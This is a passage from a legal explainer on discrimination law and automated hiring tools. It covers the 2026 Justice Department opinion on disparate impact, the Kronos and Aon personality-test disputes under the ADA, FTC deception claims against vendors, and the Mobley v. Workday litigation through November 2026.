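Dana's lawyers could respond by proposing alternatives, such as an interview that people score against a written scale, or software trained to produce a smaller gap. They could not ask for a lower pass mark for women, because the 1991 statute forbids employers to use different cut-offs by sex or race. If Dana won, she could recover back pay, but not compensatory or punitive damages, which Congress allowed only for intentional discrimination.

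### The federal government's retreat

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel set out its constitutional argument in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office argues that fear of statistical gaps pushes employers into making decisions by race, which the government may not encourage. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better on it. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that the city had discriminated against those candidates by doing so. The office concludes that disparate-impact law should cover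 only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

On this reading, Dana's case becomes much harder at every step. She would have to show that the score, and not some outside factor, caused the gap. The hotel would only have to show that the score was useful for a valid business purpose. Any alternative would have to work just as well and cost no more. Human interviewers would probably not qualify because they take far longer than software. Software with a smaller gap but slightly lower accuracy would not qualify either.

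The office is particularly critical of validation studies. It counts 34 "essential" items that the Uniform Guidelines require an employer to document for a study that links scores to job performance, 19 for a test that samples the work itself, and 25 for a test that measures an underlying characteristic, as a passion score is supposed to do. It considers these demands costly, incomprehensible to a typical employer and far beyond anything in Title VII. The complaint has some merit. A hotel with 40 employees cannot run a useful validation study, and the *Watson* plurality did not require one.

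The opinion is less convincing about precedent. It lists high-school graduation requirements among the practices that are presumptively job-related, although *Griggs* struck down such a requirement. The office answers that the facts of *Griggs* suggested intentional discrimination, even though the lower courts had found none. The opinion also takes its lenient standard of justification largely from a 2015 housing case. In the 1991 statute, Congress stated that it was codifying "business necessity" and "job related" as the Supreme Court had explained them in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*, a group that includes *Albemarle*.

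Even the office's standard would not protect every trait score, because employers would still be liable for irrational or arbitrary practices. Crystal's steadiness scores, which sometimes changed with the file format of the CV, would be hard to defend as rational.

The opinion could also expose vendors to claims of disparate treatment. In the office's view, even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. HireVue's researchers penalised their model during training for differences between groups, and a rejected applicant could use the office's reasoning to challenge this. However, a court might well distinguish designing a fairer test from discarding the results of one people had already taken.

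### Whom the opinion binds

The National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) explains that the opinion binds federal agencies, but private and state-law claims remain. The EEOC is now unlikely to take up Dana's case, but she can file a charge, get a right-to-sue notice and sue the hotel herself. The applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* have brought disparate-impact claims without the government as plaintiff. The Office of Legal Counsel also left age discrimination aside, because a separate statute covers it and the constitutional objections are weaker.

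An employer would be unwise to treat the opinion as a defence. Title VII protects employers that rely in good faith on a written opinion of the EEOC, but the Supreme Court in *Albemarle* described that protection as very narrow, and this opinion came from the Justice Department. Former EEOC leaders have called it a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

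Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep checking their hiring tools for unintentional bias. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) says disparate-impact liability has made employers evaluate their selection criteria more rigorously. An employer that stops checking saves some money and avoids creating awkward records, but a private plaintiff can still calculate the gap between groups from the employer's applicant data.

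That data may become harder to get. Besides the planned rescission of the Uniform Guidelines, Constangy's *The Big Ten* lists a separate EEOC proposal to end related record-keeping requirements. Ending them could hurt applicants more than losing the four-fifths rule would, because a court can assess a gap in selection rates without the rule, but nobody can calculate the rates without knowing who applied and who passed. As of November 2026, the guidelines still appeared to be in force.

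The EEOC has acted faster on other matters. In June 2026 it adopted an enforcement plan that puts disparate treatment ahead of disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. In July it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and ethnicity (Greene 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). On 28 October it withdrew its 2012 guidance on criminal records, but told employers they could keep lawful practices they had adopted because of that guidance. The Federal Trade Commission has also abandoned disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

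Fourteen state attorneys general, including those of California, Illinois and New York, responded to the federal campaign on 16 September 2026. In *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, they call disparate-impact liability a "longstanding, constitutional tool" and say that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a statute by order or memorandum. They accept that a business's specific needs can justify a disparity in hiring. The guidance creates no new duties and does not bind courts, but these officials enforce their own states' civil rights laws, so an employer that recruits nationally cannot rely on federal policy alone. Some states also regulate hiring software directly.

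The Supreme Court has not ruled on the Justice Department's theory. On 19 October 2026 it agreed to hear a related dispute about admissions to four selective middle schools in Maryland (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). Parents say that the district designed a race-neutral policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans. A lower court dismissed their case because Asian American students were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. The justices will decide whether people who claim that a neutral policy targeted them must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination.

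The case does not arise under Title VII, though Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that it could affect employment law. A win for the parents would not by itself end claims like Dana's, but it could make it easier for other applicants to sue a hotel whose vendor adjusted its software to narrow the gaps between groups.

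## Kronos and Aon: personality tests and disability

The main US law on trait scores that disadvantage disabled applicants is the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), which the EEOC enforces in employment. The agency's best-known dispute over such a score began at a Kroger supermarket in Clarksburg, West Virginia.

### Vicky Sandy's score

Vicky Sandy, who has hearing and speech impairments, applied to Kroger in May 2007 to work as a cashier, bagger and stocker. She took a Customer Service Assessment that Kroger had bought from Kronos, a workforce-software company. In a description quoted in the Third Circuit's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Kronos Incorporated* (2010), Kronos said the test measured "human traits that underlie strong service orientation", including "Showing respect", controlling impatience and being sensitive to other people's feelings.

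Applicants read 50 statements, such as "You are always cheerful" and "It is easy for you to feel what others are feeling", and chose an answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Sandy scored 40%. The summary Kroger received described her as less likely to "listen carefully, understand and remember". It suggested that the interviewer ask about the time she had found it hardest to understand someone and listen for clear enunciation, both of which steered the interview towards her impairments.

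The store manager interviewed Sandy and discussed her low score and lack of experience. Kroger said he found her answers "garbled and at times inaudible". Sandy said a manager told her she would not be a good fit because of the way she spoke. Kroger turned her down and later admitted relying at least partly on the score. These facts don't show how much the score mattered or which answers lowered it. If Sandy's account is accurate, the remark about her speech would be evidence of disparate treatment even without the test.

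Sandy had filed a charge, a complaint that the EEOC investigates and that normally has to come before a lawsuit. She had not sued, although ABC News covered the case under the headline *Woman Sues Over Personality Test Job Rejection* (Ellin, 2012).

### What Kronos had to hand over

The EEOC asked Kroger for studies of the test's validity. When Kroger did not supply them, the agency subpoenaed Kronos in March 2008, although Sandy's charge was only against Kroger. It later widened the subpoena to cover Kroger's use of Kronos tests nationwide and their effects by race as well as disability. Kronos objected that much of this had nothing to do with Sandy and would expose its trade secrets. A trial judge called the subpoena's scope "breathtaking" and limited the subpoena to three jobs in West Virginia over 17 months, and to validation work Kronos had done specifically for Kroger.

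The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed most of those limits in 2010. It held that the EEOC can demand material that might cast light on the allegations, and Kroger used the test nationwide for every retail job. Kronos also had to produce studies done for other customers, because they could help the EEOC judge whether the test worked and whether it screened out disabled people.

The court refused to let the EEOC extend its investigation to race. The EEOC had found an article, co-written by a Kronos employee, indicating that minority applicants did worse on the test at a large retailer. But Sandy was a white woman who had complained about disability, and the court called the request a "fishing expedition". The EEOC could have opened its own charge about race.

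The trial judge then ordered Kronos to produce other customers' studies only if it had relied on them for Kroger's test and they concerned disability. The Third Circuit's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Kronos Incorporated* (2012) removed both restrictions. Kronos argued that the Uniform Guidelines do not cover disability, so nobody had required it to study disabled test-takers. The court agreed but held that any validity studies Kronos already had were relevant.

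Kronos had more success in keeping its material confidential. The court accepted that publishing it could badly damage Kronos's business and that some confidentiality order was justified, though the EEOC had to be free to pursue other violations that the documents revealed. Kronos estimated that the widest version of the subpoena covered more than 11 million documents and would cost between $656,184 and $1,161,119 to answer. The trial judge had split a later estimate of $75,000 equally between Kronos and the EEOC, but the appeals court told him to reconsider, on the principle that a company outside the dispute should not pay as much as a party would. A vendor can therefore face large costs and have to disclose its validity evidence after a customer rejects a single applicant.

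Neither ruling decided whether Kroger had discriminated against Sandy. The investigation was still open when the Wall Street Journal published *Are workplace personality tests fair?* in 2014, and its outcome does not appear to be public.

### Kyle Behm's charges

Kyle Behm, an engineering student in Georgia, applied online in 2012 for hourly jobs at Kroger, Finish Line, Home Depot, Lowe's, PetSmart, Walgreens and Yum Brands. All seven companies turned him down, though he had done similar work before. Doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder about 18 months earlier. He told The Wall Street Journal that a Kroger employee said he had scored "red", which indicated that he might ignore customers if he felt upset or angry.

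Kyle's father, Roland Behm, a lawyer, filed charges with the EEOC against all seven companies. The agency added the complaints about Kroger and PetSmart, which both used Kronos tests, to its existing investigation. Most of the companies denied wrongdoing. Roland Behm said most also suggested they could find Kyle a job if he agreed not to take legal action.

Kroger later dropped many of the questions the Behms had objected to. Its 2012 test had about 80 personality questions, including "You are always cheerful", which had also been on Sandy's test. A later version had 12, along with hypothetical work situations and 19 sentences that began "When at work I…". The new questions were more closely related to the job, but the answers to some could still depend on a person's mental health. One asked applicants to choose between saying that nearly everyone liked them and saying that they believed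 some people did not, and depression or social anxiety could affect their choice.

In December 2017, Lowe's and the Bazelon Center, a legal advocacy group for people with mental disabilities, announced that Lowe's had changed its online screening so that people with mental health disabilities could be considered more readily. The Arc, a disability organisation, says Home Depot now lets applicants with intellectual and developmental disabilities ask it to waive its online assessment. Neither announcement shows that Behm led to the change.

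Employers facing such complaints have often changed their tests before any court ruled on them, so there are few court decisions on which personality questions are lawful. CVS and Best Buy stopped using personality tests that the EEOC suspected of excluding applicants by race or national origin. Hapner Law's *EEOC Announces Resolution of Personality Test Challenges* (2018) notes that the agency's announcement mentioned no damages or back pay.

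### Tests that screen out disabled applicants

The ADA's first restriction covers any test that excludes, or tends to exclude, a single disabled person or disabled people as a class. As under Title VII, the employer can defend the test by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Because the statute protects individuals, an applicant can rely on the connection between her condition and her score, without comparing selection rates. This matters because employers seldom know which applicants are disabled, and two people with the same diagnosis may answer a personality test quite differently.

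Suppose Dana, who has depression, applies for a receptionist job at a hotel chain that uses a questionnaire with 20 statements, each worth one to four points. The pass mark is 56 out of 80. She answers five statements about cheerfulness and mood honestly and gets one point for each. She gets 48 points on the other 15, for a total of 53, so she fails. If her average on the mood statements had matched her average on the rest, she would have scored 64 and passed. The hotel would have to explain why a receptionist needs the moods described in those five statements.

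The hotel could reasonably say that guests prefer friendly staff, but Dana may be friendly to guests on a day when she feels miserable, and her previous managers would be a better source on that than the questionnaire. A study showing that high scorers generally get better reviews would help the hotel but would be weaker evidence about Dana, especially if it included few people with depression. The ADA also requires an employer that relies on this defence to consider whether the person could meet the standard with a reasonable accommodation.

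The 2012 Kronos opinion initially misstated the burden of proof. It stated that the EEOC had to show that a test was unrelated to the job, although the statute requires the employer to show that the test is job-related. The EEOC asked for a correction, and in November 2012 the Third Circuit's order in *EEOC v. Kronos Inc* (2012) replaced the sentence with one stating that the EEOC must investigate whether the test screens out disabled people and "can investigate" whether it is job-related.

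A separate provision covers applicants whose disability impairs their sensory, manual or speaking skills. The employer must choose and give tests so that the results reflect what the test is supposed to measure, not the impaired skills. This provision closely fits Dana's case if her stammer lowers her score for passion in a spoken interview. The law firm Proskauer describes a complaint that an automated interview disadvantaged an Intuit applicant because of her hearing disability. The provision is less useful to someone whose depression affects their score on a written personality test. They would have to rely on the general rule about screening out people with disabilities.

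The ADA claim is also less vulnerable to the Office of Legal Counsel's constitutional argument, which concerns decisions by race. The ADA requires employers to treat some disabled people differently by accommodating them, and an applicant can bring an individual claim under it without comparing groups. But the EEOC now gives priority to intentional discrimination, so an applicant is more likely to have to pursue the case herself.

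### When a personality test is a medical examination

The ADA's second restriction can make a test unlawful even if it predicts performance well. Before making a job offer, an employer may not give an applicant a medical examination or ask whether she has a disability. After an offer, it may require an examination if everyone entering the same kind of job must take one. Examinations of existing employees must be job-related and consistent with business necessity.

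The leading case on personality tests is *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center*, which the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, decided in 2005. Steven Karraker and his two brothers worked for a furniture-rental company that merged with Rent-A-Center. To be considered for promotion, they had to take a set of tests that included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which clinicians use to help diagnose mental illness. Test-takers had to respond to statements about hearing voices and their soul leaving their body. Rent-A-Center counted each person's "deviations" from the results it wanted, and anyone with more than 12 could not be promoted.

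Rent-A-Center argued that it had used the MMPI to measure personality traits. No psychologist had interpreted the results, and the company had used a scoring method designed for employment instead of the clinical one. The trial judge agreed that the company had not given a medical examination. The Seventh Circuit reversed because the MMPI was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness and Rent-A-Center's use of it could hurt the prospects of people with mental disabilities. An employer therefore can't make a clinical test non-medical by changing the scoring.

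EEOC guidance lists seven factors for deciding whether a test is medical, including whether a health professional gives or interprets it, whether its purpose is to reveal an impairment, and whether it normally takes place in a medical setting. One factor can be enough. In 2015, the US retailer Target agreed to pay $2.8 million to settle EEOC findings about a pre-hire assessment, in which psychologists asked the questions and interpreted the answers, and about other tests (Fortune, 2015). The findings about three of the tests concerned race and sex, so the payment was not only for the psychologists' medical examination. Target told Fortune that it still believed it had done nothing improper.

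An ordinary personality test is usually not a medical examination. The EEOC's guidance treats tests of honesty, preferences and habits as non-medical, and the Kronos statements about cheerfulness and empathy are probably non-medical too. A statement RadioShack used, "Over the course of the day, I can experience many mood changes", is closer to a medical question. In 2011, Rhode Island regulators found probable cause to believe that CVS had broken a state law against asking applicants about their health by using statements such as "Many people cannot be trusted". The Wall Street Journal reports that CVS removed the questions and settled without admitting wrongdoing.

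Whether a test counts as a medical examination matters because an employer cannot defend a medical examination given before a job offer by showing that it predicts performance. Several federal courts have also let people challenge such examinations without proving that they have a disability. But a test that is not medical can still screen out someone like Behm, so avoiding clinical questions removes only part of the legal risk.

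### Accommodation and the withdrawn guidance

An employer must make reasonable accommodations for an applicant's known disability unless doing so would cause undue hardship. Extra time may be enough for a timed puzzle, but it will not help someone who has to agree or disagree with "You have no big worries", because the difficulty is the statement's content. Another assessment, an interview with a person, or a waiver like Home Depot's might be more suitable.

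Applicants generally have to ask for an accommodation, which is difficult if they do not know what a test measures. Behm had not told Kroger about his diagnosis, and the law did not require him to. Some applicants also worry that asking will count against them. The Home Depot promises on its *Online Assessment* page that requests play no part in selection and that hiring managers do not see them unless the accommodation is otherwise apparent. This addresses the worry if applicants see the promise before they start.

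In 2022 the EEOC published guidance on how the ADA applies to hiring software, which TechServe Alliance's *EEOC Guidance on Disability Discrimination and Artificial Intelligence Under the ADA* still summarises for employers. In one of the EEOC's examples, a personality test that asked about optimism might unlawfully screen out an applicant with major depression, even though those questions did not ask about health. The agency also warned that a vendor's "bias-free" claim might refer only to race, sex and similar characteristics. Checking a test for racial gaps involves comparing groups, but disabilities vary too much for one comparison to cover them.

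The EEOC removed the guidance from its website in January 2025, after President Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI. The guidance explained the agency's view of the ADA but created no duties, so its removal did not change the statute or the earlier court decisions. Parallel guidance from the U.S. Department of Justice was still online in July 2026. According to that guidance, employers' tests and games must measure relevant job skills, not an applicant's disability. Employers can no longer cite the EEOC's document as current policy, but treating its removal as permission would be risky.

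### The complaint against Aon

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, tried a different approach in May 2024. It asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Aon Consulting, a vendor that says it administers more than 30 million assessments a year. The ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) concentrates on three products:

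- ADEPT-15, a personality test that scores 15 traits, including liveliness, composure and positivity.
- vidAssess-AI, which scores video interviews using ADEPT-15's traits.
- gridChallenge, a cognitive test in the form of a game.

The ACLU alleges that ADEPT-15 tests for traits that are close proxies for autism, depression and anxiety, and that most jobs probably do not require these traits. A person with depression might score low on positivity, and an autistic person who finds groups exhausting might score low on liveliness. According to Daily Dot, an autistic applicant who took the test recalled statements such as "I tend to avoid large groups of people" and "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face". These resemble common descriptions of autism. The applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* make a related argument about gaps in employment, which can result from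 illness.

The overlap makes it plausible that ADEPT-15 screens out some autistic people, but it does not show how many. That would depend on how an employer weighted the traits and where it set the pass mark. The ACLU says there is no indication that Aon took even basic steps to assess this risk. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Law360 that vendors tend to ignore disability more than race, sex or age.

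The ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024) cites Aon's own study of gridChallenge, in which non-white groups scored lower on average than white test-takers, with the largest gap for Black test-takers. Aon could answer that these averages do not establish a large gap in selection rates at any particular employer.

Aon told reporters that its assessments follow industry best practice and legal and professional guidelines, and that clients use them alongside other screening methods. The FTC has not announced any action on the complaint.

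The ACLU had filed EEOC charges against Aon and one of its customers on behalf of a biracial, autistic applicant, whom it did not name. In December 2025, Dustin Jones, an applicant who fits that description, sued Aon and MarketStar, which runs sales teams for other businesses, in Chicago under Title VII and the ADA. Jones's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) alleges that MarketStar required ADEPT-15 and gridChallenge for all its US jobs and automatically rejected or downgraded people with low scores, often before anyone read their applications. The EEOC had dismissed his charge and given him notice of his right to sue, but this was not a finding that the tests were lawful.

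Jones wants to represent Black applicants and everyone with "a diagnosed mental health or cognitive condition" who took the tests. The second group may be harder to certify as a class. Black applicants can compare their selection rates with those of white applicants, but autism, obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder could affect a personality score in different ways. Aon and MarketStar can argue, as Walmart did in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, that these claims have too little in common, and Jones can reply that everyone took the same tests.

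### Deception and unfairness under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim about its product before making it.

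The ACLU quotes many such claims from Aon's marketing. Aon advertised "fair[] for all: no adverse impact" and said its assessments were "scientifically proven not to have bias for or against any groups". It told applicants that there was "no possibility of bias" because no supervisor was needed. The last claim is the hardest to defend, because removing the supervisor does not remove bias in the questions. Aon's guide for applicants discussed help for people with visual or motor impairments but did not mention that a disability might affect the traits being scored.

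Aon may have a better defence of "no adverse impact". In employment law, adverse impact usually means a substantial difference in selection rates, and Aon might be able to show that its customers' rates were close enough. It also described a case study in which applicants who reported disabilities passed at a similar rate to those who did not. But many disabled people do not report a disability, and a combined pass rate could hide a lower rate for autistic applicants. One case study would also be weak evidence for a claim about "any groups".

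A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The ACLU says that applicants lose job opportunities and that employers lose good candidates and risk being sued. An applicant can hardly avoid a test that the employer requires. Aon could point to benefits such as faster hiring and more consistent treatment, and it could dispute whether job applicants are "consumers". The deception claim largely avoids the dispute over who counts as a consumer because employers buy the tests and read the marketing.

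Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so neither Dana nor her hotel could sue a vendor under it. The hotel might have a claim under its contract or state law if it had relied on a vendor's false promise. It could not use that promise as a defence against Dana's ADA claim, because a vendor's assurance does not make a test job-related.

In December 2024, the FTC accused IntelliVision, which sells facial-recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product had no racial or gender bias. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision said it had trained the software on millions of faces when it had used images of about 100,000 people. The company settled and agreed not to misrepresent how well the software worked for different groups. The FTC could make a similar case against a vendor of trait scores used in hiring.

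More recent action has concerned accuracy. In 2025, the FTC alleged that Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate when testing showed 53% accuracy on general text. Workado settled, according to the watchdog Truth in Advertising's *Workado Settles FTC Complaint Challenging AI Detection Claims*. Anyone selling a trait score as "80% accurate" likewise needs test evidence for that figure, including an explanation of what counts as a correct score for passion.

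The policy statement that the FTC proposed in 2026 on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems could also create a risk for vendors that try to reduce bias. The ACLU (2026), which opposes the proposal, says the FTC wants to hold companies liable for undisclosed ideological objectives or for attempts to comply with state anti-discrimination laws. If the FTC adopts that approach, a vendor that adjusts its model to narrow the gaps between groups could face a deception claim for not telling customers. Disclosing the adjustment would reduce that risk but could give a rejected applicant evidence for the kind of disparate-treatment claim that the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion encourages.

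## Mobley v. Workday: whether the vendor is liable for discrimination

*Mobley v. Workday*, filed in February 2023, is the leading American case on whether a vendor is liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. Derek Mobley sued only the software company, unlike Dustin Jones, who sued both Aon and the employer that used its tests. Workday is a California business whose software is used by more than 11,500 organisations, many of which use it to collect and screen job applications. The federal court in San Francisco has let most of the case proceed but has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

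### One applicant, more than 100 employers

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised his allegations in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every application failed. One was for a Hewlett Packard job whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing there. He sent another, to Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m.

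Mobley could point to all of his rejections in a suit against Workday, but a suit against any one of those employers would have rested on a single unexplained rejection. Lin later accepted this reasoning, comparing his record to that of 100 similar, qualified applicants who were all rejected by the same employer. Epstein Becker Green (2026) writes that the court has also allowed claims against employers to proceed, but Workday is the only defendant.

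Judge Lin dismissed the original complaint in January 2024 but allowed Mobley to amend it. According to Law and the Workplace (2024), Mobley had not specified whether the software screened people using employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both. The two sides still dispute which it used.

### How far the case concerns trait scores

The court papers describe several products, and most of them do not score personal qualities.

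| Product | What it does | Trait score? |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate Skills Match | Compares skills in the application with those in the job posting and reports a "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" match | No |
| Spotlight | Rates how well an application matches the job requirements | No |
| Fetch | Suggests past applicants for open jobs | No |
| Assessment Connector | Learns which candidates an employer disfavours, according to Mobley; links employers to other companies' AI, according to Workday | Unclear |
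| Personality tests and "pymetrics" | Supply test results that Workday's tools use to recommend or reject people, according to Mobley | Yes, if the allegation is right |

Spotlight and Fetch come from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Mobley alleges that many employers required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and that people with depression or anxiety are likely to do worse on it. The ACLU made a similar claim in its complaint about Aon. Lin relied on Mobley's allegation when she let the case continue, but she did not find that such tests existed or worked as he described.

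The personality tests have since become less prominent in the case. In a November 2026 brief, Workday listed the challenged features as Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch. The case is therefore unlikely to settle whether a passion score is valid or unfair to disabled applicants. It still matters to vendors of trait scores because whether a vendor is an agent depends on which part of hiring the employer has handed over, not on what the software measures.

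### July 2024: Workday as an agent

Title VII, the ADA and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) apply to employers and employment agencies, and each defines "employer" to include "any agent" of one. On 12 July 2024, Lin held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was its customers' agent. Employers traditionally decide whom to reject and whom to interview, and he alleged that Workday's customers had delegated these decisions to its software. The rejection emails he received in the middle of the night supported his claim that no person was involved.

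Lin found it irrelevant that software did the work. She cited a 1982 case about a company that ran an employer's pension plan and allegedly used life-expectancy tables that gave men higher payments. The company was liable because the employer had delegated its responsibility for benefits, and the court did not ask how the company did its calculations. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the same company could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that paid women less.

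At the hearing, she had also asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this. If the employer didn't know, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor was liable as an agent.

Lin used another example to show the limit on who counts as an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort people by birthdate and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet itself plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

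The judge rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. An employment agency has to "procure" workers, which means finding them, and Mobley had found the jobs himself. Workforce Bulletin reports that the EEOC, which supported Mobley, had called Workday an employment agency because it screened and referred applicants. Fetch looks more like recruitment than Candidate Skills Match does, but it was not yet part of the case.

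Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is different from intending them. That left the claims of disparate impact by race, age and disability. At this stage she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true.

### May 2025: the age collective

The ADEA lets people with similar claims join a collective action by opting in. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Lin allowed notice to be sent to applicants aged 40 or over who had used Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". To qualify, a person must show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and did not recommend hiring them. Workday must also have passed that result to the employer or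 rejected the person automatically.

Workday replied that it doesn't recommend anyone, so the collective had no members. Lin pointed to the labels Workday's software produces and said a "low" match could count as denying a recommendation. She left the parties to work out whether "fair" or "good" would count too.

More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software, and commentators have treated this as the number of applications in the collective. Lin called the figure a rough estimate that ignored the limits in her definition of the collective. It overstates the collective's size because one person can send hundreds of applications and many employers never turned on the AI features.

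In July 2025, Judge Lin expanded the collective to include applicants processed with HiredScore's Spotlight and Fetch features. Workday had objected that HiredScore was a separate product on a separate platform, but she left any differences in how the products score people for a later stage of the case.

### March 2026: older applicants

Workday then argued that the ADEA lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have held the same, so an older applicant who brought such a claim in Chicago or Miami would probably lose. Lin disagreed with those courts on 6 March 2026.

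Her ruling also addressed *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Workday argued that *Loper Bright* undermined a 2017 decision by another judge on Lin's court that had let applicants sue. HR Dive (2026) reports that Lin said the 2017 decision had not depended on deference and that the EEOC's longstanding view was still persuasive.

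On 27 March, Workday filed a motion for permission to appeal immediately (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*, Stanford Law Review Online). If an appeals court eventually sides with Workday, the collective will lose its federal claim, even if the evidence about the software is strong.

### May 2026: bias tests and applicant data

Workday has tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, and the applicants asked for the data, code and results. They argued that engineering work does not become legal advice just because a lawyer is in charge of a data file. On 28 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the request because attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected all three. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains that she was persuaded because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data themselves, the purpose was to get legal advice, and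 Workday had not submitted the results to a regulator. A lawyer's choice of which groups to compare can reveal how the lawyer sees the case.

They also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet. Beeler disagreed, because Workday had not used the results to defend itself in court. Lin left the decision in place on 24 June. A day or two earlier, Workday had said that it tests its products rigorously "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday can therefore advertise that conclusion without giving the plaintiffs the evidence, but it will probably have to hand over the data if it relies on the results at trial.

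Privilege is less useful to a vendor that needs evidence to sell its product. Kronos had to give the EEOC its validity studies. A vendor that shows a study to customers would struggle to claim that the study is confidential legal advice.

Beeler also refused the applicants' request for data on everyone who had applied to Workday's customers. Workday did not control the data, because under its standard contract the "Customer owns all right, title and interest to its Customer Content" (quoted in CDF Labor Law, 2026). Lin asked for a second look at whether Workday possessed the data anyway, since it sits on Workday's servers. In July the court found that it did not, because Workday's contracts bar it from freely entering customers' password-protected accounts (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*).

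The applicants need that data to compare selection rates. They have subpoenaed employers, but some replied that Workday should supply the data, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Beeler did order Workday to produce its federal filings on its own workforce, because it hires with the same tools. Those filings may show what Workday knew about demographic gaps, but they cover only one employer.

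### June 2026: California law and gaps in employment

By 2026, three more named applicants had joined Mobley, and the complaint also alleged sex discrimination and violations of California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that the California statute could not protect people who lived and sought jobs outside the state. At a hearing on 15 June, Lin called this position "odd" for a California company because it seemed to expose Workday to the laws of every other state and country instead.

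The judge ruled against Workday on 22 June, holding that a state can regulate conduct inside its own borders wherever the injured person lives. The applicants had alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* adds that Workday's liability under the statute does not depend on proving that a customer broke the law, because an agent is directly liable for its own part in the hiring process. The ruling gives the applicants a partial fallback if they lose the federal age claim, and it makes a vendor's location matter to applicants across the country.

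Lin also let Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, continue her disability claim. Lin had dismissed an earlier version in March because it did not explain how the software could disadvantage someone with a physical disability. Hughes now alleges that the tools use employment gaps, medical leave and similar patterns as proxies for illness. A model could lower an applicant's score for a year spent in cancer treatment without having any data on the diagnosis.

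That mechanism is plausible, and a vendor that scores "dependability" from CVs could easily reproduce it. But people also leave work to raise children or because they lose their jobs, so Hughes will need evidence that the software used employment gaps and that this screened out disabled applicants. Lin decided only that Hughes could add the allegation. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. The plaintiffs have since filed a fourth amended complaint, and Workday has denied liability.

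### November 2026: the fight over group claims

The applicants now want to represent nationwide classes of people alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Unlike a collective, a class can include people who have not signed up. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings.

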